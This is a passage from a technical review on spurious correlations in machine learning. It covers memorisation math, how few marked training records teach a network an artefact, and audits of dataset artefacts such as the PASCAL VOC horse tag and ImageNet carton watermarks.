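The bounds hold for linear classifiers on the easy tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed but did not explain the growth in the weights. They also tested neural networks, which the theory does not cover. In one dataset of cats and dogs, most pictures were tinted blue and a few green, and the tint was not correlated with the species. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test pictures were tinted green. They traced the drop to a correlation between the species and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which a person looking at the pictures would not notice.

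### A calculation with memorisation

The analysis so far assumes that the model must fit the conflicting examples with the same rule as the other records. If it can memorise them instead, they do much less to correct it, and a small calculation gives the number of conflicting examples at which this matters.

Let the core feature equal y. Let the spurious feature equal 3y in most records and −3y in m conflicting ones. Each conflicting record also has a private coordinate, an input that has size s in that record and is zero in every other. It might be a particular scratch on a photograph. The model adds up a core weight a times the core feature, a spurious weight b times the spurious feature, and a private weight times any private coordinate. The maximum-margin solution has the smallest sum of squared weights for which every record has yf of at least 1. Writing c for the size of each private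 weight, with its sign chosen to help, the conditions are:

$$a+3b\ge 1\ \text{(ordinary)},\qquad a-3b+sc\ge 1\ \text{(conflicting)}$$

For the ordinary records, a = 1 − 3b is just enough. The shared features then give a conflicting record only 1 − 6b, so its private coordinate has to supply the missing 6b, which makes c = 6b/s. Substituting these values leaves one quantity to minimise:

$$(1-3b)^2+b^2+\frac{36\,m\,b^2}{s^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad b=\frac{3}{10+36m/s^2},\qquad a=1-3b$$

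A new conflicting case has no memorised coordinate to rescue it. Its yf is 1 − 6b, and the model gets it wrong if that is negative. For s = 10:

| Conflicting records m | Spurious weight b | Core weight a | yf for a new conflicting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.131 | −0.74 |
| 10 | 0.221 | 0.338 | −0.32 |
| 22 | 0.167 | 0.498 | −0.004 |
| 23 | 0.164 | 0.508 | +0.015 |
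| 100 | 0.065 | 0.804 | +0.61 |

The model classifies new conflicting cases correctly only if the training set contains at least 23 conflicting records. It fits the training set perfectly in every row, so the failure can't be detected from training accuracy. Without the private coordinates, a single conflicting record would make b zero. Doubling s to 20 makes memorising easier and raises the largest number of conflicting records at which the model still fails on new conflicting cases from 22 to 88.

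The number of ordinary records is absent from the formula only because we simplified by giving those records no private coordinates. If they also have private coordinates of size 10, their number matters a little. The model then needs 22 conflicting records to get new conflicting cases right when there are 1,000 ordinary records, and 18 when there are 100.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result of this kind. Its records have a noisy core feature, a noisy spurious feature that agrees with the label more than half the time, and many coordinates of random noise that differ between records. As the collection grows, a linear classifier with very slight regularisation fits every training record. If the random noise vanishes, the classifier also labels new records correctly. Otherwise, it predicts the value of the spurious feature for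 every new record. This requires many noise coordinates and a spurious feature strong enough for gradient descent to learn it first.

They conclude that spurious correlations do not always cause poor generalisation by themselves, but do so in combination with memorisation. This is too strong as a general rule, because neither the top row of the table nor the slow correction that Nagarajan and colleagues found with four kinds of record involves memorisation. More narrowly, memorisation explains why a model that has seen many conflicting examples can still get new ones wrong. It may also explain part of Shah and colleagues' results. Their networks scored 98–99.9% in training while using a feature that was only 95% accurate, so the networks had probably memorised most of the exceptions.

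Bayat and colleagues looked for memorisation on Waterbirds, the standard dataset of bird pictures with land and water backgrounds. They estimated how much including each picture in the training set raised the model's confidence in that picture's label. The effect was larger for birds on a background unusual for their type, as their account predicts.

Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, starts with two networks that each learn from a random half of the data and make predictions for the other half. These show what a biased model would predict for a record it has not memorised. A third network then trains on all the data, with an adjusted version of these predictions added to its scores. When the biased prediction is wrong, it raises the record's loss, and the network has to learn some other feature to lower it.

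The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, the celebrity faces, sentence pairs (MultiNLI) and online comments (CivilComments). All the methods trained models without group labels, but used group labels on a separate set of records to choose the final model.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival method | Memorisation-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.5% | 88.1% |
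| Celebrity faces | 47.2% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 70.3% | 74.0% |

The method beat ordinary training on all four datasets and beat its rivals on three of them. Average accuracy fell on the first three of the four, for example from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds. Without any group labels, the method's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 68.1%, compared with 72.2% for an older method that uses the same pair of networks.

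Memorisation is not always harmful. In a small regression task with noisy targets, Bayat and colleagues varied the strength of each record's private features. When these features were very weak, the model memorised the noise but still learned the underlying curve, whereas with features ten times stronger it learned only part of the curve. Memorising a true but unusual record can also help the model with similar cases later, which is one argument for keeping such records.

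### Are larger models worse?

Larger networks can rely more on artefacts. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) enlarged models well past the size needed to fit every training record, both in simulations and on two image datasets. Average test error fell, but error on minority groups could rise. The effect depended on the proportions of majority and minority records and on how clean the spurious signal was. They attributed it to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer records.

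Giving the minority records extra weight did not fix the problem in large models, but discarding majority records did. The maximum-margin calculation behaves in the same way. Extra weight does not change its solution, because each record must reach a yf of 1 however many times it counts. If every record has a private coordinate, discarding ordinary records until there are as many as conflicting ones makes b exactly zero, because using the artefact then does not reduce the amount of memorising needed.

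It is less clear that model size is harmful in general. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the harm in training that reweights the minority, which left open the effect of size under ordinary empirical risk minimisation. The paper measures reliance on the spurious part of the input by how closely the output follows the label when only that part carries information about the label. It proves a trade-off between this reliance and test loss on data like the training data, so some reliance can lower that loss. The theory begins with regularised linear regression and extends to some large non-linear models.

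Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that extra parameters often improve generalisation when spurious correlations are present, and they describe this observation as unexplained. Sagawa and colleagues' finding is best taken as a warning about large models that fit every record, especially where developers rely on reweighting to protect a minority. It does not show that making a model smaller will stop it from using an artefact.

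### Outliers that pull in opposite directions

The network does not always memorise conflicting examples. While it confidently misclassifies them, they have nearly the greatest possible influence on its updates, and a few can disrupt training.

*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) reports this in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Rosenfeld and Risteski tracked the loss on every picture and selected those whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. These pictures formed pairs of groups. The two groups in each pair shared a prominent feature but had different labels. In one pair, the first group showed planes against a blue sky and the second showed other things against a blue sky.

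Early in training the network cannot tell a bird from a plane, so associating sky with planes is a quick way to reduce the loss. A step that strengthens this association lowers the loss on pictures of planes and raises it on pictures of birds by a similar amount, and the next step does the reverse. These swings grow, but at first they have little effect on the overall loss because few pictures contain a lot of sky. Eventually the overall loss jumps, and the network then either relies less on the sky or moves to a quite different set of weights.

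Rosenfeld and Risteski saw the pattern in several kinds of image network and in language models. In one pair of groups from the language models, a colon was followed by "the" in one group and by a new line in the other. The features are not always spurious, as one pair involved wheels and headlights, which cars and trucks share. The groups are outliers in the network's internal features and need not contain extreme pixel values. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted them by eye and did not formally define an outlier. They proved that the mechanism occurs in a two-layer linear network and conjectured that it explains why larger networks become unstable.

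### Large learning rates

If confident errors can make a network stop relying on a shortcut, causing more of them early in training might help. Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates do this. Large steps make the scores grow quickly while the network still relies on the artefact, so it soon makes confident errors on the conflicting examples.

Under the loss formula, records that conflict with the artefact make up more of the total loss as the network follows the artefact more confidently. Suppose 2.5% of the records conflict. They account for about 10% of the total loss when the network's scores have size 1, and 95% when the scores reach size 5. Training then behaves almost as if the data had been reweighted in favour of the conflicting records.

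Barsbey and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, digits and photographs with planted artefacts, Waterbirds and the celebrity faces, using several kinds of network, including a transformer, the design behind current language models. Larger learning rates consistently improved accuracy on tests that removed or reversed the correlation, until training broke down. Raising the learning rate helped at least as much as changing other standard settings, such as batch size and penalties on the weights. In experiments with one type of image network, the runs in which conflicting examples had reached the largest share of the loss also tended to score best.

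This appears to contradict Shah and colleagues, who tried a range of learning rates and found that networks still used the worse feature. Differences in the data may explain this. In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, the records that the simple feature got wrong all lay close to its cut-off, so a network would make those errors with little confidence. Barsbey and colleagues mostly used artefacts that pointed clearly to the wrong label in 2.5–10% of the training records.

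They say they are far from a complete explanation and have not studied several spurious correlations at once. Their proof assumes that the network already follows the artefact and describes what happens as its scores grow without limit. The mechanism also requires examples that conflict with the artefact and that the network misclassifies, so a larger learning rate should not be expected to help if every cow in the collection stands on grass.

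## Controlled experiments: how few planted records are enough

The theory explains why a network might rely on an artefact, but not how many records must contain the artefact for the network to learn it. Researchers measure this by planting an artefact in chosen records, training one network on the altered collection and another on the original, and comparing their predictions. Only the artefact differs between the two collections, so researchers can attribute any difference in the predictions to it.

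Many of these experiments add an artefact to a large share of the training data. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), for example, puts a watermark on every training picture of the digit six. Artefacts on only a few records are harder to notice when cleaning data, and fewer studies have examined them.

### One to three marked pictures

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) studied spurious correlations that appear in only a few training examples. They cite a face-recognition network whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The network gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background.

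The main experiments used the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothes of Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training pictures each, and the 50,000 small training photographs of CIFAR-10. Each dataset has ten classes. In each run, the researchers chose a target class, such as the digit zero, picked n of its training pictures at random and added the same pattern to all of them, capping any pixel that went over full brightness. They raised n from 0 through 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 up to 5,000.

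They tried seven patterns. The last column of the table gives the average size of the change to a CIFAR-10 picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values.

| Pattern | Description | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | Weakest small mark | 0.84 |
| Small 2 | Stronger small mark | 2.57 |
| Small 3 | Strongest small mark, in the top left corner | 4.34 |
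| Random 1 | Fixed noise over the whole picture, up to 25% of full brightness | 7.72 |
| Random 2 | The same, up to 50% | 14.54 |
| Random 3 | The same, up to 100% | 23.20 |
| Core | A shape like the digit one, designed for marking zeros | 8.00 |

To measure what a network had learned, they added the pattern to test pictures and recorded how often the probability of the target class c rose by more than a threshold ε:

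$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr_{x}\big(f_c(x+\text{pattern})-f_c(x)>\epsilon\big)$$

Here f_c(x) is the probability the network gives to class c, and ε is 1/10 for ten classes. The score is the share of test pictures for which the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than ten percentage points.

With the strongest random pattern, the score was significantly higher with three marked pictures than with none, on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. In some cases one marked picture in 60,000 was enough. Each result is an average over five networks with different random starting weights.

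Weaker patterns had less effect. The correlation between a pattern's size and its average score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. These correlations are based on only seven patterns per dataset, but they suggest that the main result depends on a pattern that covers the whole picture with bright noise. The position of the pattern mattered less. During training on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues randomly shifted and flipped the pictures, which moved the pattern around, but the networks still learned it.

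Accuracy on clean test pictures barely changed, so a developer running an ordinary test would have had no reason to look for the pattern. Accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10 across all patterns and all numbers of marked pictures. The range on Fashion-MNIST was wider, from 85.9% to 90.3%, with an average of 89.0%.

A higher spurious score does not necessarily mean more errors. If the probability a network gives to a picture being a zero rises from 0.02 to 0.13, the rise counts towards the score, but the network will usually still give the same answer. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy after adding the pattern to every test picture outside the target class. Accuracy on these pictures was already lower for networks that had seen no marked pictures, especially with the strongest noise, because the noise obscures the picture. It began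 to drop further at around 10 to 100 marked pictures, which is 0.017–0.17% of a set of 60,000 or 0.02–0.2% of a set of 50,000. (The paper prints smaller percentages, which do not match its counts.) One to three marked pictures could change the network's probabilities, but it took roughly ten times as many to clearly reduce its accuracy.

In *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) focused on artefacts that occur exactly once. In one experiment they printed the invented name "JOHN" on a single training X-ray and put a black rectangle of the same size on all the others. They report that networks can memorise such a feature, and warn that a model might then misdiagnose other patients whose names have been left on their scans.

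The researchers investigated the cause with artificial data in which two coordinates determined the label. A third coordinate was 1 in one record and 0 in all the others. Of 500 networks, 82.6% became more confident in that record's label when the researchers set the third coordinate of other records to 1. When the third coordinate varied at random in the other records, the figure fell to 41.4%. A mark therefore seems easier to learn when nothing else in the data resembles it.

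The percentages need a baseline, because they count every network with a statistically significant rise in confidence, however small. A network's random starting weights make it respond even to inputs it was never trained on. If those responses were as likely to go up as down, close to half of the networks might pass the test without having memorised anything. The fall from 82.6% is informative, but 41.4% alone is weak evidence of memorisation. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each score with the scores of networks trained on no marked pictures.

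### Ten pictures with a natural background

Added noise does not look like the artefacts in ordinary photograph collections, so Yang and colleagues also used NICO++, a set of 55,838 photographs. Each has one label for the object, such as an aeroplane, and another for the context, such as autumn, water or dim light.

They trained on 70% of the photographs. In each trial they removed every training picture with a chosen context, then put back a few that all showed the same class of object. The network might see autumn only behind aeroplanes, for example. They then counted how many test pictures of other objects in autumn the network labelled as aeroplanes.

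Ten such pictures, 0.018% of the whole collection and about 0.026% of the part used for training, produced a significant increase in five of nine trials. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in nine trials on average at the usual 5% level. For two of the three contexts, grass and dim light, 100 pictures were enough in every trial.

This result is more useful than the noise experiments for judging real collections, but it is less uniform, since ten pictures had no significant effect in four of the nine trials. The network had already trained on a large general collection of photographs, so this earlier training did not reliably prevent the problem.

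### Why the effect starts so early

Yang and colleagues explain the early rise with a linear model. Half the records have label +1 and half −1. The core part of the input is x_inv for positive records and −x_inv for negative ones, with random noise of variance σ²_inv added to both. A share γ of the positive records also contain the artefact x_sp, in a separate part of the input where the noise has variance σ²_sp. The model minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

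Let Δ be the rise in a record's score when someone adds the artefact. For small γ, solving their equations gives:

$$\Delta\approx\frac{\sigma_{inv}^2+\lambda}{\sigma_{inv}^2+\lambda+\lVert x_{inv}\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{\gamma\lVert x_{sp}\rVert^2}{2(\sigma_{sp}^2+\lambda)+\gamma\lVert x_{sp}\rVert^2}$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the length of x_sp in places where its own equations give the length of x_inv.)

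The left-hand fraction sets a ceiling on Δ, which is higher when the core feature is noisy. The right-hand fraction rises from 0 towards 1 as γ grows, reaching 0.5 when γ equals 2(σ²_sp + λ)/‖x_sp‖². A strong artefact that looks the same every time therefore needs very few records to bring Δ to half its ceiling. The table shows Δ when x_inv has length 1, σ²_inv is 1 and λ is 0, so the ceiling is 0.5. Each column uses a different ratio of the artefact's squared length to its noise variance.

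| Positive records marked | Ratio 10 | Ratio 500 | Ratio 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.00025 | 0.012 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 0.024 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

In the last column, marking one positive record in 10,000 produces over two-thirds of the maximum effect, and marking a hundred times as many adds comparatively little. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition at γ = 0, but the curve is very steep there rather than discontinuous.

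A watermark or logo belongs towards the right of the table because software prints it almost identically each time. An autumn background belongs further left, since it varies much more between photographs. This may be why the natural contexts had a less consistent effect than the noise, although Yang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their analysis carries over to neural networks.

### What reduced the effect

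In the linear model, raising λ is a possible remedy, because λ is added to σ²_sp in the formula. An artefact with a squared length of 5 and a noise variance of 0.0001 gives the ratio of 50,000. Setting λ to 0.01 makes σ²_sp + λ about a hundred times σ²_sp. With 0.01% of the positive records marked, Δ falls from 0.36 to 0.01, while the weight on the core feature falls by only about half a percent. Adding random noise of variance 0.01 to the training inputs has the same effect on the fitted weights.

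Yang and colleagues tested both ideas on networks, using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and noisy inputs. At a suitable strength, each lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on marked pictures without much loss on clean ones. Neither fully stopped the networks from learning the pattern.

Gradient clipping, which limits how far a single step can move the weights, helped only when it was strong enough to reduce ordinary accuracy too. Changing the training algorithm made only a slight difference.

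Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) sound more pessimistic in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*. They report that the usual methods for preventing overfitting did not stop networks from memorising a feature that occurred once, and that the amount of memorisation varied a lot with the random seed. The two studies are compatible if weight decay weakens the association without removing it. Because memorisation varies between training runs, a single run is poor evidence that a remedy has worked.

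Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the pattern from networks that had already learned it. They used two data-deletion methods and specified the pictures whose influence should be removed. One method continued training without the marked pictures for another 70 passes through the data, as many as in the original training. The other used influence functions to estimate the weights the network would have had without those pictures. Neither method changed the spurious score much.

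In a straight-line fit, deleting the odd point and fitting again removes its effect completely. Continued training, however, starts from the weights the model has already learned. A plausible reason it fails to remove the effect is that nothing in the remaining pictures corrects the weights that respond to the pattern. For example, a pixel at the edge of a digit picture is normally black, so its value is zero and gradient descent does not change its weights. Deleting the bad records may therefore not be enough unless the developer also trains a new model.

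The type of network also mattered, at least for small marks. With the strongest small mark, only fully connected networks, which give every pixel its own weights, learned the association from fewer than 100 marked pictures. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, needed somewhat more, and the deeper convolutional networks hardly learned it. One of the deeper networks had 134 million parameters, so size alone did not make a network vulnerable, whereas Sagawa and colleagues found that size did harm. But Yang and colleagues tested the deeper networks only on CIFAR-10 and the others only on digits and clothes, so the differences may come from the data rather than the networks.

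### Eyeglasses on one face in ten

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) created a correlation by selecting photographs instead of altering them. They trained a network to classify celebrity faces as male or female. In one version of the training set, 10% of the men and none of the women wore eyeglasses.

The network then did much worse on women with glasses than one trained only on faces without glasses, and worse still when half of the male faces wore them. The spurious feature therefore did not have to appear in most of a class to hurt performance, although it does in standard benchmarks such as Waterbirds. The paper shows these results only as bars, so exact figures are not available.

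According to the paper, the version with 50% glasses had 5,000 women and 5,000 men. If the version with 10% glasses was the same size, it had 500 men with glasses, which is a small minority but more than a handful. They would make up 10% of the men and 5% of the whole set. The absence of glasses among the women may matter as much as the number of men wearing them, because the training set then had no woman in glasses as a conflicting example.

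### The same mark on easy and hard pictures

A second experiment by Mulchandani and Kim kept the number of marked records fixed and varied which ones they were. They first trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 for ten passes and measured its error on each picture. If p is the list of probabilities it gives to the ten classes and y has a 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, the difficulty of a picture is the length of the difference:

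$$\text{difficulty}=\lVert p-y\rVert_2$$

They then drew a vertical line through the middle of each of the 100 easiest or 100 hardest pictures in one class and trained a new network. The marked pictures made up 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. To test the network, they drew the same line on pictures of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the marked class.

By the end of training, the network misclassified almost none of the test pictures if the line had been on the easiest training pictures, but almost all of them if it had been on the hardest. This held for lines of different strengths. As the researchers moved the line from easier to harder groups of 100 pictures, the errors rose more than proportionally.

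The result also held for text. Mulchandani and Kim used MultiNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. They removed every record with a negation word, then added "never" to the end of 100 of the 57,498 contradictions (0.05% of all 191,504 training records). The table gives the worst-group accuracy on records with the other two labels, after they added "never" to those records too.

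| Contradictions with "never" added in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest | 1.04% |

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy records do not contribute to spurious correlations. The text result does not fully support this, because the easy records still caused a drop of 12 percentage points. But the gap between the last two rows is very large, even though both training sets had the same number of marked records.

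The pull of a record on its own score, 1/(1 + e^(yf)), explains much of this. Suppose the core features give an easy picture a yf of 4 and a hard picture a yf of −1. The pull is then 0.018 for the easy picture and 0.73 for the hard one. A hundred easy pictures exert a total pull of 1.8 on the weight on the line, and a hundred hard pictures exert a total pull of 73, about forty times as much.

The network could instead memorise each hard picture, but that would require a larger sum of squared weights. Suppose each of the 100 scores needs to rise by δ, and that the line and each picture's unique details all have size s. One shared weight on the line raises all 100 scores and adds (δ/s)² to the sum. Separate weights on each picture's unique details would add 100 times as much. For easy pictures δ is close to zero, so the network gains little from using the line or memorising the picture.

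The timing partly fits this account. When the line was on easy pictures, the network relied on it in the first half of training and stopped relying on it in the second. Easy and hard pictures have the same influence at the start, so the network would be expected to learn the line in both cases. The later recovery is harder to explain, because every training picture with the line had the same label. Weight decay, which Mulchandani and Kim used, may have shrunk a weight that was no longer needed. They also cut the learning rate tenfold exactly halfway through training, which could have affected the timing.

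If difficulty matters this much, the number of marked records only partly measures the danger. Yang and colleagues marked pictures at random, so their small groups must have had different mixes of easy and hard pictures. This may explain some of the variation between their results.

Developers can't easily use this to find dangerous records in an existing collection. Mulchandani and Kim measured difficulty before they added the line to the images, whereas a strong artefact already in a collection changes the measurement. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows on Waterbirds that removing the background can greatly change a picture's difficulty score. A common-looking bird may therefore seem hard only because it is in an unusual place. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that if the spurious feature is strong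 and common enough, the records that match it have lower expected loss early in training, however clear their core features are. Mulchandani and Kim found a similar limit to their own remedy. Pruning the hardest records needs group labels when the artefact is strong.

### Choosing which real scans to include

Some artefacts affect the whole image too subtly for anyone to draw them on. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) instead chose which real scans to include, as Mulchandani and Kim did with faces. They used magnetic resonance scans from over 900 breast cancer patients at one hospital. Each scan has about 250 images, or slices, and the task was to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one.

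The hospital had scanners with two magnetic field strengths, 1.5 and 3 tesla. For training, Won and colleagues took slices with tumours only from the 1.5 tesla scanners and slices without tumours only from the 3 tesla scanners. The validation set, which they used to choose the best model, followed the same rule. They had picked 150 patients at random beforehand for the test set, so field strength did not predict the label there.

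| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (150 training patients) | 0.71–0.75 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Ethnicity | 0.81–0.85 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.71–0.85 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70–0.75 | 0.74–0.77 |

The ranges cover a convolutional network and a transformer. When field strength was tied to the label, both were nearly perfect in validation but little better than chance on the test set. Won and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and got about the same result each time. They say people cannot distinguish the two kinds of scan by eye, so a radiologist looking through the training images would not have found the problem.

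The field-strength models did not fail for lack of data, since they were trained on 9,562 slices and the models in the first row did far better with only 6,490. The other features had modest effects. The ethnicity models had fewer slices than those in the first row, which may explain some of their small loss, and the loss for type of surgery is hardly visible. Won and colleagues examined over 100 features but report only a selection, so the table does not show how common strong effects are.

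SpurBreast also reports a similar collapse, to 0.52, after images were flipped so that orientation matched the label, but that artefact was planted in the usual way. The artefact matched the label perfectly in both cases, so SpurBreast shows how completely a network can rely on a hidden artefact, but not how few records are enough to cause this.

Selecting which records to keep can also create a spurious correlation in text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a set of restaurant reviews in which every review that mentions the ambiance is positive and every other review is negative. The researchers produced this set by discarding the reviews that did not fit the pattern.

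### From planted artefacts to real ones

Marking ten pictures in an experiment shows what happens when a collection contains ten such pictures, but not how often real collections do. A stray mark can match a single label by chance, like the rare word in four reviews. With ten equally common classes, the probability that k marked records all share a label by chance is 10 × (1/10)^k, which is 10% for two records, 1% for three and one in a billion for ten.

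Accidents can therefore easily produce the situation that Yang and colleagues created by marking one to three pictures, particularly in a large collection with thousands of stray marks. Ten marked records with the same label almost always have a common cause, such as a single photographer who supplied them all. Only examining real datasets can establish how common such causes are.

In all the experiments with rare marks, the mark also never appeared with another label in training. A real photographer's logo on ten pictures of cows would probably be on one or two pictures of camels as well, and these conflicting examples would make the network somewhat less likely to rely on it. The experiments that found the largest effects from the fewest pictures also used the most conspicuous pattern.

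It is unclear whether these numbers hold for larger datasets. Yang and colleagues trained most of their networks for 70 passes through the data, so a single marked picture could affect the weights 70 times. Their three main datasets are also almost the same size, so their results can't show whether the effect depends on the number of marked records or on their share of the data. In the linear model only the share matters, so ten marked records would have far less effect in a dataset of 60 million than in one of 60,000. If the number matters in large networks, collecting more data would not weaken the effect of marked records in this way. Researchers have tested this possibility by planting documents in the training text of language models.

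## Dataset audits: tags, watermarks and annotators' habits

Some of the most widely used datasets in machine learning contain groups of records that come from the same source and carry a mark, such as a tag or watermark. Published cases can't show how common this is, because researchers report the artefacts they find but seldom the classes where they found none. The better audits also test whether a trained model depends on the artefact, usually by editing records to add or remove it.

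### The tag on the horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object, which researchers used for years to compare image models. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep neural network on this collection. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The table gives each model's average precision, which is high when the model ranks pictures of a class above the rest.

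| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Dog | 42.3% | 76.2% |
| Cat | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The older model did much worse than the newer one on other animals but about as well on horses. An algorithm that traces a prediction back to the pixels behind it highlighted the tag. The classifier no longer detected a horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, and it did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. The ordinary test could not reveal this because about a fifth of the horse pictures in the test set also had the tag.

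The tag can't explain the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures lack it. Many of the untagged pictures show riding competitions, and the classifier also treated hurdles as evidence of a horse. The clearest demonstrations of the tag's effect are edits to single pictures. These show that the tag can determine a prediction, but they don't measure how many horses the model would miss without it.

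Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues think its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses, had already taught it what horses look like. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ImageNet, because they had adapted the network to the task with pictures from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, where the tag may be rarer.

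The network did rely on a different artefact. To make every picture square, the researchers had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels, which gave many aeroplane pictures plain blue strips. The network used these strips to recognise aeroplanes, and its output changed a lot when the researchers filled the gaps differently. They had missed this when they inspected individual explanations by eye. An audit of the original photographs would not have revealed it either, because the strips were not in them.

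### The watermark on the cartons

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" (cardboard box) class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre. The watermarks contain the names of carton factories or of people to contact there, so the pictures are probably sellers' promotional images. This is unproven, as Li and colleagues only conjecture that the correlation between watermark and class comes from pictures on the web. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) adds that a domain name or a timestamp often appears in the bottom right corner. It also credits earlier work with finding that VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, used the characters to recognise cartons.

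None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, so in this case the ordinary test did show a sign of the problem. ResNet-50, a standard network, recognised 48% of the cartons, compared with 76% of all pictures. But a low score on one of a thousand classes could have many causes.

Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark on every validation picture to isolate its effect. It repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", which they chose partly because models responded to watermarks whose wording differed from that in the training pictures. The table shows some of the models they tested.

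| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark | Change on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 points | +34 points |
| MAE | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 points | +30 points |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 points | +18 points |
| CLIP | LAION, 2 billion from the web | 77.9% | −3.6 points | +16 points |

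Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average, while accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points.

The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall, because text across the middle of a photograph could confuse even a classifier that had never learned a shortcut, but it should not make a carton easier to recognise. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%, or from 24 to 44 of the 50 pictures.

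The carton shortcut explains only part of the fall in accuracy. The watermark raised ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" about a hundredfold, from 0.07% to about 7.6%, but accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so many of the wrong answers were probably other classes. *Mark My Words* (2023), another audit of ImageNet, found watermarks on training pictures and tested how well the outputs for different classes separated marked pictures from clean ones. The outputs separated them much better when the watermarks were Chinese characters than when they were Latin characters, Hindi characters or numbers, so the sensitivity is not confined to the carton class.

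Training on more data reduced the effect but did not remove it. LAION also contains watermarked cartons, and a larger web crawl presumably collects more pictures from the same kind of seller.

Later work uses watermarks to test other methods. *SwordBench* (2026) takes ten ImageNet classes and adds a class-specific watermark, such as the word "church", during training to make models more sensitive to it. It then keeps the pairs of class and watermark that cause large drops in accuracy. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the drops don't measure how often watermarks mislead models trained on unaltered images.

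### When one cure makes another fault worse

Li and colleagues report that many methods, including some designed to combat shortcuts, reduced a model's reliance on one shortcut but increased its reliance on others.

Their results for one modified ResNet-50 illustrate the problem. It was trained on pictures repainted in different artistic styles so that it could not rely on texture. Adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network, but lowered its overall accuracy by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7, though it started lower, at 60.1%. Whether the repainting increased reliance on the watermark therefore depends on the measure.

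For a controlled test, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as saloons, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the added object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) puts the training set at 8,000 pictures. With these proportions, both features match the car in 7,220 pictures, only one matches in 760 and neither matches in 20.

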